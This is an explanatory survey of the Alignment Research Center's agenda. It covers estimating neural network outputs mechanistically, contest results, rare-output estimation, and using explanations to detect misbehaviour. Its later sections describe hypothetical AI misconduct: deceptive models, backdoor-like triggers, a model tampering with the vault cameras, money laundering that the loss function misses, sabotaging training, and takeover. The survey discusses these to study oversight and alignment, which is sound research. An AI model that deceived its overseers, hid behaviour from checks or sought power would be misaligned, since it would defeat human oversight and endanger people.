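The networks in Phase 1 had the least favourable shape for cumulant propagation. Under the conjectured formula, the bound on its error at K = 3 is 512 times larger there than in Phase 2. *A technique census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) collects participants' own measurements from the contest forum. One participant found that third-order propagation improved on a simpler version 46-fold at depth 4 but only 1.3-fold at depth 32, where it was also unstable. Small errors in the averages stayed the same size from layer to layer, so they accumulated. The fourth-order version ran out of memory even on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

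Many of the more successful published methods ran the network on carefully chosen inputs. A ReLU network without constant terms doubles its output when its input doubles, so a method can account exactly for the input's length and average only over its direction. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) did this by cubature, which replaces random directions with a fixed set, in this case 66,048 directions that give the exact average of any polynomial of degree up to five.

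Two participants each entered a cumulant method and a method of another kind. *Phase 1 write-up* describes a version of cumulant propagation adapted to 32 layers and gives the score of the same participant's sampling entry. The other participant, Team Puffi, changed how cumulant propagation simplifies its description of each layer (*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*). The team's better entry, which it describes in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ran the network on a structured set of inputs and corrected the result using an analytical estimate from the early layers.

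| Method | Score on the public test networks |
|---|---|
| Cumulant propagation adapted to 32 layers | 17.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Cumulant propagation with a different simplification | 16.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sampling | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Cubature | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Structured inputs with an analytical correction | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

AIcrowd changed its method of counting operations during the phase, so small differences in score mean little, but the gap between the two groups is large. Cubature uses no random numbers, but it treats the chosen inputs as representative of the others, so it isn't mechanistic in Winer's sense. The last method in the table, a hybrid, suggests that an analytical estimate too inaccurate to use alone can still improve one based on running the network.

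The published methods may not be the best. According to the census, entries at the top of the leaderboard had errors of a few billionths, far below those of any published method, and the entrants had not explained their methods. However, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

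### Phase 2

The change in shape had a large effect. The most detailed account is *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, a participant who ranked about tenth of 139 in September. The figures below are for 504aldo's entries and ARC's own example. AIcrowd graded both on its public test networks.

| Version | Squared error | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's covariance propagation | 393 × 10⁻⁸ | 2% |
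| With third-order cumulants | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% |
| With an approximate fourth order | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% |
| After reducing the cost | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% |

In 504aldo's own measurements, the final version scored about 200 times better than sampling. The factorised algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget at this size, so most of the work went into reducing that. Contributions from early layers mattered even at the end of the network, and leaving them out made the error at least six times larger. Claude wrote the code, and 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments.

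The fourth-order step is less clearly mechanistic than the rest. 504aldo noticed that the part of the fourth-order information that mattered was roughly proportional to the covariances, with one constant for each layer. Using this rule halved the error without extra computation, but nobody has explained why the rule holds. The constants came from fitting eight networks, so using them on new networks assumes that those are similar to the original eight. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC said it was less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or on finely tuned constants.

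The leaders in September had slightly lower errors than 504aldo and used only about 15 per cent of the budget. 504aldo didn't know how they did it, but found that combining the analytical method with sampling helped very little at this size. Plain sampling therefore probably doesn't explain the leading scores, though some entries may have used learned corrections.

Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The prizes depend on a final run on new networks, and a participant replying to AIcrowd's announcement said the winners would be named on 15 November. AIcrowd does not appear to have published a final ranking by early December, so it is unclear whether the leading entries were mechanistic.

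### What a failure at greater depth means

The Phase 1 results are good evidence against using the existing forms of cumulant propagation on deep, narrow networks. They don't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that some mechanistic estimator can match sampling for each architecture. Wu and colleagues believe that someone could develop a method whose error doesn't grow with depth, but they don't have one. The success of 504aldo's method in Phase 2 gives the principle limited support, since the organisers chose a shape that suited such methods.

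Even for random networks, the theorems prove less than the principle, which requires the estimator to match sampling on a given network as ε approaches zero. The theorems assume that the network gets wider as ε shrinks. If the width is fixed, sampling can always become more accurate with more samples, but adding cumulants may stop improving the estimate. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in that case, or when the depth grows without limit.

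## What happens with trained networks and rare outputs?

Cumulant propagation ignores high-order cumulants, which measure dependencies among many neurons at once. This works on wide random networks because those dependencies are usually too small to matter. Training can make a few of them large, because some of the changes that lower the loss may rely on them.

Suppose ten activations are each +1 or −1. The first nine are independent coin tosses, and the tenth is the product of the other nine. Any nine of the ten are independent, so every average, covariance and joint cumulant up to the ninth order is the same as for ten independent activations. A neuron that responds only when all ten equal +1 does so with probability 1/512, but an estimator that stops at the ninth order would give 1/1,024, half the true value. Such a dependency would be very unlikely in a random network, but a trained network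 might have it because its task involves checking whether a count is odd or even.

A network of width 256 has 256¹⁰ tenth-order cumulants, or about 10²⁴, which is too many to track. However, 80 bits are enough to identify the ten neurons that matter, and ARC hopes to give the estimator this kind of information as advice. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice to suit the new weights after each step of gradient descent. ARC expects this to be much harder than the base case and does not have such an algorithm.

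### Weights as a typical draw

One form the advice could take is a new probability distribution, chosen so that the trained weights look like a typical random draw from it. Suppose a layer has 256 inputs and 256 neurons, and its weights are

Wᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ + uᵢvⱼ

where R is random noise and training has added the pattern uᵢvⱼ. The pattern makes every neuron respond to the same combination of inputs, so the neurons are correlated in a way that an estimator for purely random weights would miss. Describing the pattern takes 512 numbers, compared with 65,536 for the whole layer. Given those 512 numbers, the estimator can account for the pattern directly and treat the rest as noise. ARC's Mike Winer describes this strategy as turning a worst-case problem into an average-case one.

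Winer connects it with sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which a given string is typical. A random string of a million bits has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the string can output it. But its sophistication is tiny, because it is a typical member of the set of all million-bit strings, which a short program can specify. Sophistication therefore measures only the string's structure and not its noise, and good advice should likewise contain only structure.

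ARC doubts that the idea works in exactly this form. A network could begin by computing a one-way function of its own weights and base the rest of its computation on the result. The estimator might then need a compressed description of that result, which a description of the weights would not provide.

### A trained second layer

The first trained network that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has seriously attempted has a single, very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and gradient descent trains only the second. ARC wants an estimator that matches sampling for every possible choice of second-layer weights, on average over the random first layer. It does not expect cumulant propagation to work, because some choices of second-layer weights make high-order cumulants the largest.

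Let f(x) be the sum that enters the final activation function. Anyone who knew the average, variance and higher cumulants of f over random inputs could work out the network's average output. ARC approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs and calculates the cumulants from its coefficients. A polynomial of degree two shows how this works:

f(x) = Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ Bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ − Σ Bᵢᵢ

If B is symmetric and the inputs are independent bell-curve variables with average 0 and variance 1, then f has average 0 and

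variance = Σ aᵢ² + 2 Σ Bᵢⱼ²

third cumulant = 6 Σ aᵢBᵢⱼaⱼ + 8 Σ BᵢⱼBⱼₖBₖᵢ

Each term is a product of copies of the coefficient arrays a and B, summed over the indices they share. A polynomial of higher degree also has arrays with three or more indices, called tensors. ARC's general formula for each cumulant is an infinite sum over all the ways of joining the arrays.

ARC has solved half of the problem. The advice can supply the tensors, and it has room for all the necessary ones as long as the estimator has to match fewer samples than there are hidden neurons. ARC also believes that an algorithm could learn them alongside gradient descent. ARC still has to approximate the infinite sum quickly enough. Brute force works if the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, but otherwise ARC needs a way to recognise which terms are negligible. ARC had not posted a solution on its blog by mid-November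 2026. Even a complete solution would cover a narrow case, because the hidden neurons keep their random weights and so never learn to detect anything new.

### AlgZoo

In AlgZoo, the collection of test models that ARC released in early 2026, training sets all the weights, but the networks have only 8 to 1,408 parameters. Some are transformers, and others are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. The four tasks are to find the position of the second-largest number, the median, the position of the median, and the longest cycle (a chain of links that returns to its start).

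For ARC, explaining one of these models means estimating its accuracy from its weights. The practical standard is again to match sampling, while a full understanding requires the total surprise to be no greater than the optimisation behind the model. ARC has spent most of its time on the models that find the second-largest number.

| Length of sequence | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
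|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Complete |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete, and roughly matches sampling |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial, with no estimate that matches sampling |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC built an ideal version of the network by hand. Its output for the first position is x₁ − x₀ and its output for the second is x₀ − x₁, so the higher output always marks the smaller number. The trained network compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁ instead, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in different regions of the input space. In the two regions where a difference between them can cause errors, they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The boundary between the network's two answers is therefore tilted very slightly away from the line x₀ = x₁, and the network gives wrong answers only for inputs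 that fall between the two lines. This gives an error rate of

1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits: 14 from checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them, 4 from finding which coefficient is larger in each of the other four regions, and 22 from the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training. But the analysis goes through the regions one at a time, and their number grows exponentially with depth. For the model with three numbers, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

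The 432-parameter model is too large for this approach, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable role and found five. After each new number, neuron 2 holds approximately the maximum of the earlier numbers, or zero if they were all negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the new number exceeds that maximum. For the sequence 0.3, 1.2, 1.5, neuron 2 is at about 1.2 and neuron 4 at about 0.3. At the next step, neuron 2 adds these two values to get the new maximum of 1.5.

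Neuron 7 holds the overall maximum minus the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same, except that neuron 6 leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC extended the idea by hand to a network with 22 hidden neurons that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn, and it reached 99 per cent accuracy.

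This does not explain the accuracy of the trained network. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC has not matched to anything in its hand-built version, and the small errors in the descriptions of the first five add up. Readers who worked on the problem found more of the structure, including that setting every input except the largest two to zero raises the accuracy to 100 per cent. But they relied partly on correlations observed while running the network, and ARC wants these correlations deduced from the weights.

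Sampling is hard to beat even here. Ten thousand runs of the model take about 29 million multiplications and estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has challenged others to match this with a mechanistic method. The method is judged by its average error over many noisy copies of the model, so that one lucky guess doesn't count. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough. In the comments on *Returning to ARC* in August 2026, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us".

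A participant in ARC's estimation contest claimed in a reply to have already computed the accuracy of the 432-parameter model from its weights, using code that remains private. The answer, 0.953019, matches a sampling estimate to all six decimal places. Two independent calculations would rarely agree so closely, because even a million samples leave a typical error of about 0.0002. The method may therefore have classified the errors on the same sampled inputs, in which case the answer would not be a mechanistic estimate.

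### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC's first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), tested a more limited kind of estimate on larger trained networks. The task was to estimate how often transformers with one, two and four layers would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely one to come next, given random sequences of tokens from eight distributions. For each distribution, the test used 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model, which took far more computation than the estimation methods were allowed.

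They compared two approaches. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the target, samples them more often than they would normally occur, and corrects for the difference. Suppose the target appears only when two particular tokens are both in the input, and each appears independently with probability 1/1,000, so the true probability is one in a million. If the sampler includes each token half the time instead, a quarter of its inputs produce the target. Each of these inputs was (500)² = 250,000 times more likely than under the original distribution, so the sampler divides by that number and gets 0.25/250,000, or one in a million. But if a different pair of tokens also produces the target and the search never finds it, the estimate will probably be too low. If the search finds nothing, the estimate is zero.

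The second approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from their activations, so it needs no input that produces the target. The better of its two versions, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), first rescales the final activations so that they are uncorrelated. It then splits each one into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, and combines every first part with every remainder. From 65,536 activations it can make about 4.3 billion combinations, and it counts how many would produce the target. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but the rescaling guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on one another, as the example of the ten activations shows.

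Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and that both did better than ordinary sampling. The size of the lead is hard to interpret because it depends on how one scores the estimates. For a true probability q and an estimate p, their loss was

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities. Someone estimating the probability of a real catastrophe would not have known probabilities to fit the formula to.

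*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) repeated the comparison with a family of scores that stay finite when an estimate is zero and need no adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD never did, but its estimates tended to be too high, especially for these tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method based on multilevel splitting, which replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. It starts with a population of activations drawn from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones. It discards those furthest from producing the target, replaces them with altered copies of the survivors, and repeats this with stricter thresholds until the target is the model's top choice. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that survive each round. For example, if a tenth survive each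 of nine rounds, the estimate is one in a billion.

| Score | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal penalties for guessing too high or too low | Splitting is best | Splitting and QLD tie | Splitting is best |
| Heavier penalties for guessing too low | QLD beats splitting | QLD beats splitting | QLD beats splitting |

These results suggest that importance sampling's earlier lead depended partly on the adjustment. QLD does better in the second row because its errors are mostly in the direction that is penalised less, which may suit a safety audit where a false alarm is better than a missed danger. Splitting was closer to the truth overall, but its accuracy varied more from token to token. The comparison is least reliable for the rarest tokens, since even 4.3 billion inputs produce a one-in-a-billion output only about four times, which leaves an error of about 48 per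 cent in the "true" probability.

All these tests used small models and inputs made of independent tokens, which are very different from real prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues studied full replies, estimating how often a model would give a harmful reply if asked the same prompt repeatedly. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method alters the model's activations to make harmful replies common, then uses importance sampling to correct for the change. This needs far fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, but it does not estimate how often a rare input would trigger a harmful reply.

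### Does the experiment count against ARC?

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, devoted *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), the third post in his critical series, to this use of ARC's ideas. Asked about Wu and Hilton's paper, he called it a negative result for the agenda because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. He said these first experiments were not conclusive, but he thought nobody should count the paper as evidence in ARC's favour.

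Parulekar and Liu's results weaken this objection but give ARC little support. QLD assumes independence, but it extrapolates from sampled activations in the last layer without analysing how the earlier layers produce them. Splitting has the same limitation. Neither method is mechanistic by Winer's rule, so their successes and failures provide little evidence about estimates deduced from all of a network's weights.

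ARC's main reply is that searching for inputs must fail in some cases. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that misbehaves only when the scrambling function SHA-256 maps its input to one particular 256-bit string. No feasible search will find such an input. Importance sampling would return zero, while treating the function's outputs as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, makes a similar point with a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers might never write an input that triggers the change. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents estimates of rare outputs as a possible way to reduce the risk of deceptive alignment.

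The argument shows that a better method than search could be valuable, but not that one exists for trained networks. Replying to Matolcsi's series, another ARC researcher defended the agenda by pointing to a more modest goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. The researcher thought such a framework would probably be useful for something, even if the plans Matolcsi criticises failed. The 432-parameter model in AlgZoo is an early test of whether ARC can build one.

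## How would better estimates reveal what a model knows?

ARC's recent work has been about accurately estimating a network's average output. To learn anything about honesty from such estimates, researchers have to choose the right output to average. ARC's researchers have outlined this part of the agenda, but it is less developed than the estimators.

### The 2026 plan

Mike Winer of ARC set out the plan in four steps:

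1. Monitor the network's training and record structure as it enters the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the network will receive, and estimate the probability of a catastrophe.
4. Train the network to lower that estimate.

The catastrophe could be direct, such as a coup, or indirect, such as sabotaging the training of a newer model that then carries out a coup.

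Winer lists five ingredients, one of them optional. None is complete.

| Ingredient | What ARC has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators | Methods that beat sampling on some wide random networks | Methods for trained networks and for other architectures, such as transformers |
| Structure turned into advice | A guess that good advice is a kind of compression | One non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
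| Descriptions of real inputs | A list of well-defined technical questions | Most of the work on them |
| A definition of good behaviour | Two general approaches from other researchers | A way to use either with ARC's methods |
| Anomaly detection (optional) | An informal idea | A mathematically well-defined conjecture |

The first two steps are meant to keep the estimator as well informed as the network by adding each fact the network learns in training to the advice. Suppose a model learns that a certain compound makes refrigerators work better but ruins the ozone layer, and no human knows about the second effect. An overseer with only human knowledge would approve the compound, but an estimator whose advice included what the model had learned would give a high probability of catastrophe. The advice would then contain the model's latent knowledge in a form that developers could use. Winer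 thinks it is "very loosely correct" to say that this amounts to training a second model that is inherently honest. He expects developers to use the estimator to align the network and then deploy the network.

The fourth step addresses a weakness of ordinary training, in which the loss depends only on how the model behaves on its training inputs. Christiano points out in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that a deceptive model can behave exactly like a well-meaning one on those inputs and get the same loss. An estimated loss could also cover situations that developers can't stage, such as a real opportunity to seize power. A commenter asked whether models would learn to game the explanation instead. Christiano replied that ARC would test any proposed algorithm against a model that was trying to do this. Planning such a test gives no reason to expect that an algorithm will pass it. The student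 network that Wu and colleagues trained on an estimated loss was far too small to provide evidence either way.

Winer thinks the definition of good behaviour is the most neglected part of the plan. The plan needs a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world, even if the function is too slow to use in practice. No concise set of rules captures morality, so current proposals defer to people. Corrigibility defers to the user's future self, while indirect normativity defers to the model's guess about what an idealised future self would want. Winer favours a modest version in which the AI keeps users safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their later judgment. But an AI could earn a favourable judgment by manipulating the user, much as a plan for the vault could earn approval by rigging the camera.

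### Asking what an investigation would find

An explanation of the kind ARC wants would not list the model's intentions, so Christiano proposes asking about consequences. If people suspect a takeover attempt, they could ask the estimator, "What's the chance that something would look horribly wrong if I investigated this incident?" He expects the probability to spike when the model starts trying to take over.

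A formula from Christiano and colleagues fits this question. Let M be the model, x* the current input, and C a check that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

G(C(M(x*)) | Π, the record of M's computation on x*)

where Π is a set of arguments that explain how M and C work. Here C is the investigation. It might take months, so nobody could carry it out for every output. The estimator would use only the explanation and the computation that M has already done.

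Suppose the investigators would open the vault the next morning and test the diamond. Under a plan that keeps the doors locked, the predictor computes that the diamond stays on its pedestal. The investigators would then find it there, so the estimated chance of a bad finding is low, perhaps one in 100,000. Under another plan, a robber takes the diamond while a device feeds the cameras a false picture. The predicted footage looks the same, but if the predictor's computation reflects the theft, it implies that the investigators would find an empty pedestal. The estimate then rises to nearly 1, so the owner can reject the plan without knowing how the predictor represents diamonds.

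This works only if the estimator can connect the theft to an inspection that the predictor was never trained to forecast. The explanation may need additions to make that connection. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano writes that one explanation about as large as the network should be enough to answer typical questions about it. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice.

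The estimate is also limited by what the model has learned. If the vault's AI builds a second AI to guard the diamond, people can't be sure that the second is aligned, and Christiano accepts that the first can't be sure either. ARC's methods are for aligning systems built in the current way, and he doesn't claim that they guarantee the alignment of every system those systems build.

### When the investigation would be fooled too

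Suppose the robber leaves a copy of the diamond that passes every test the investigators would run. Even a perfect estimator would then return a low probability that they would find a problem. The estimate would be correct, but the owner would have asked the wrong question. Like the human simulator from ARC's 2021 report, the estimator predicts what people would conclude, though from much better evidence than camera footage.

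Christiano suggests a stronger question: what would people find if they shut down all the AI and investigated at the most damning moment? In the vault, this could mean stopping everything halfway through the theft, with the false feed switched off and the diamond in the robber's hands. Nobody could do this for every plan, so the estimator would have to work out the result of an investigation that never takes place. Christiano thinks answers to such questions would give ARC most of what it wants, and that getting them would require solving the core difficulties of alignment. But he calls the approach "far from bulletproof". For example, if the tampering relied on physics that humans have no concept of, investigators might not recognise it at any point.

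His longer-term proposal is to refer to the causes of observations instead of the observations. He would define the presence of a diamond as the property that normally causes certain patterns in what people observe. A false feed or a perfect copy could produce the same patterns, but it would be a different cause, so it would not count as a diamond no matter how many investigators it fooled.

Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center includes a small test case from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. One sensor reports whether the cell at (25, 25) is alive, and another does the same for (75, 75). In the training data, whenever the second sensor shows a live cell 200 steps after the first, a glider has travelled from one to the other. Someone who saw only the sensor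 readings and had no concept of a glider could still define a crossing as the usual cause of this 200-step delay. If two separate gliders later hit the sensors 200 steps apart, this would not count as a crossing, because the same readings would have a different cause.

Identifying which cause people mean is harder. A camera's image of a diamond depends on the diamond, the light, the lens and the signal in the cable. With only one sensor, Christiano sees no way to single out the diamond. With a camera and a pressure plate, one can look for the earliest point where the causal histories of the two readings meet. ARC's two-sensor test is based on this idea. Real observations are related in many more ways, and he hopes these relationships would identify the diamond more precisely. In 2026, his account of why this should work was still incomplete. ARC is currently trying to explain computations,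 where the quantities have exact definitions. It plans to move on to observable events that are still easy to define, and has left hidden properties, such as the presence of a diamond, for later.

### Safe distillation

Sometimes people can define the right answer but can't afford to compute it. Safe distillation is meant for these cases. Christiano and colleagues describe a slow network s that people trust and a fast network f that they don't. Both have learned the same task and behave similarly on the training distribution. Given an unfamiliar input x*, the aim is to estimate what s would output without running it. The first step is to find arguments Π that explain why the two networks agree, so that the estimate

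G(E[‖f(x) − s(x)‖²] | Π)

is low. Here ‖f(x) − s(x)‖² is the squared distance between the two outputs. The second step is to run f on the new input and compute

G(s(x*) | Π, the record of f's computation on x*)

Suppose both networks classify plans for the vault as safe or unsafe, and they usually agree because both compute whether a robber could get through the door. On x*, f computes that the robber gets in but outputs "safe". The explanation for their agreement depends on the computation about the door, so the estimator should return "unsafe", as s would have.

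Anomaly detection has no trusted network to define the right answer. It starts with arguments Π that explain why a model M has a low loss L on ordinary inputs, and then computes

G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π)

If this estimate is high but the actual loss on x* is low, M has done well for some other reason. In an example that Christiano and colleagues take from Neyman's thesis, a financial assistant has a low loss in training because it makes good financial decisions. On a new input, its loss is low because it launders money in a way the loss function doesn't detect.

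The second formula for safe distillation includes the record of f's computation, but the formula for anomaly detection leaves out the record of M's. With the whole record, the estimator could calculate that the loss was low, whatever the reason. Anomaly detection also has to separate money laundering from an honest new investment strategy, which could also have a low loss for an unfamiliar reason. In safe distillation, s settles such cases. However, safe distillation recovers only the answer that s would give, so it won't reveal anything f has discovered that s would miss.

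### Inputs known only from samples

ARC's estimators for random networks assume that the inputs follow a known formula, such as a bell curve, but a deployed model receives whatever people type. Nobody can deduce from its weights how often users ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, so someone has to count the requests. Winer allows this kind of counting because nature, unlike the network, has not been optimised to fool anyone. He makes an exception for data poisoning, where someone plants harmful examples in the training data.

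To do better than sampling, the estimator also needs an assumption about the kind of distribution the data come from. In Winer's example of a bell curve with an unknown average, suppose the variance is 1 and the network fails whenever its input exceeds 3. If the true average is 0, the network fails with probability 0.00135. Running the network on 1,000 inputs and counting the failures gives an estimate with a typical error of about 0.0012, nearly as large as the probability itself. Using the same inputs to estimate the average, and then calculating the probability from the curve, reduces the typical error to about 0.00014.

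The improvement depends on the assumed shape of the input distribution. If extreme inputs are more common than a bell curve implies, the calculated probability will be too low, and 1,000 samples may contain too few extreme inputs to reveal the error. Winer also mentions much more flexible assumptions, such as inputs produced by a generative model with unknown parameters. ARC had spent very little time on these problems when he wrote.

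Christiano distinguishes learning about the data from explaining what the network does with them. For example, a model that uses a calculator relies on the calculator being accurate, which is a fact about the model's environment. ARC would learn such facts with ordinary machine learning, using a loss that rewards accurate predictions of various intermediate quantities. But how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen to a particular opponent depends only on the rules and the two programs. ARC would have to deduce this more accurately than it could estimate it by playing out games.

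This division doesn't remove all dependence on how machine learning generalises. Christiano acknowledges that the learned hypotheses about the data must still hold up in new conditions. In 2025 an ARC researcher hoped to leave real data aside for a while, but after an exchange with Matolcsi agreed that no realistic alignment application could avoid the problem, since any model that poses a serious risk will have learned from real data. Christiano thinks ARC could test its approach fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, such as a Python interpreter.

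### Does the plan need anomaly detection?

Neyman's 2025 post for the Alignment Research Center uses anomaly detection to deal with models that could fool the checker C. Developers would first make C robust enough that a model could fool it only by deliberately working out how. They would then build a detector A, which returns 1 when C approves an output for an unusual reason and 0 otherwise, and train the model to minimise

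E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}]

The quantity inside the brackets is 1 if the checker rejects the output or approves it for the wrong reason. At the same time, the developers would search for inputs that maximize the average. In the vault, C corresponds to the cameras, and A is supposed to detect plans that pass the camera check by tampering with the cameras.

In 2026 Winer listed mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as optional. He thinks it would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked, but he writes that he "can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work", and he has the impression that nobody else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible. MAD took up about a third of ARC's research in 2022, but it is now mostly on hold while ARC first tries to explain why models get a low loss.

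Christiano still believes explanations will make it possible to define a loss in terms of causes. He has not developed the idea much recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

Winer calls anomaly detection optional, and it may well be if an investigation would uncover any serious misbehaviour, because a good estimate of what the investigation would find could be enough. If a model can fool the investigation, ARC needs some way to refer to the diamond itself. Its most developed proposal, the two-sensor test, is an extension of anomaly detection, so the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge still depends on anomaly detection. Winer also notes that anomaly detection might distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one where someone has hacked the cameras.

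## Can explanations of large models be found in time?

All of ARC's uses for explanations depend on finding them for large trained models before AI systems overtake the people doing the research. Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026 because he thought this was worth attempting even though it was unlikely to succeed. He presents the work as a backup plan. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

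Most of those methods try to make models generalise well from training, use monitoring and control to prevent a takeover, or detect misalignment. Christiano expects methods of the same type to fail together. If very capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards, adjusting the training won't help. Monitoring stops working once people can't recognise a malicious plan even when someone points it out, and detecting a problem doesn't show how to fix it. He thinks ARC's methods would probably work even if every competitive way of training produced models that seek reward. This makes them a valuable backup even if they are unlikely to succeed.

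### Christiano's two bets

Christiano's case depends on two claims. The first, a form of the no-coincidence principle, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. He thinks this is less than 50% likely.

The Hadamard conjecture is one awkward case for the claim that explanations exist. The conjecture is that for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s with that many rows, all perpendicular to one another. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, recalled in 2025 that mathematicians overwhelmingly believed the conjecture, but that nobody at ARC could find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to hold that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the explanation.

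Christiano appeals to the history of mathematics to support the claim about how much work it takes to find explanations. Mathematicians found and reliably explained thousands of interesting patterns by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour, so with the right set-up it might find the explanations too. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he applies the idea to chess. If someone wrote a chess program by hand, people would also have to write its explanation by hand, and ARC conjectures that this would not be much harder than designing the program. For a neural network, gradient descent would find both the network and its explanation.

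The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because patterns that people can find by hand may be unusually easy to explain. Some explanations also took far longer to find than the patterns themselves. Chebyshev's observation about primes, for example, went unexplained for decades.

One commenter called the plan a bet on P = NP, the claim that computers can quickly find any answer they can quickly check. The reply was that the plan might well fail but isn't really related to P = NP. ARC plans to build explanations alongside training, so it doesn't need an algorithm that can explain any circuit from its finished form alone.

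Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real data, and to use those explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. His odds imply that ARC could easily run out of time even if explanations can be found efficiently. If the chance of that were 40 per cent, for example, ARC would succeed in time in only a quarter of those cases.

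He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of eliminating the risk would reduce it to 18 per cent. He estimates a smaller reduction, presumably because success would leave some risk and because others might develop the same methods without ARC.

Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months (between February and August 2027). The next milestone he mentions is the AlgZoo models, but he doesn't name a result that would settle the matter.

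Christiano also gives one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. Existing methods are probably good enough in principle, but developers may apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover, so a researcher might do more good by improving them. A commenter disagreed that existing methods are good enough in principle, and saw no alignment technique now in use that could scale to superintelligence. If the commenter is right, a backup plan is more valuable than Christiano's figures suggest.

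### Does explaining a model require explaining the world?

Matolcsi's greatest fear about finding explanations is about empirical regularities, ARC's term for facts that a model picks up from its data, such as "Obama" following "Barack". An explanation has to take some of these as given, and it is hard to decide which.

Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not a theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them. A search that rewards good explanations might therefore try to rediscover Newton's laws. It could use far more computation than training did, and exhaust its compute budget before reaching anything related to deception. ARC could limit the search to what the model "knows", but Matolcsi worries that this treats the model too much like a person. The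 idea of knowing makes no sense, for instance, for a tiny network that finds the second-largest number in a list.

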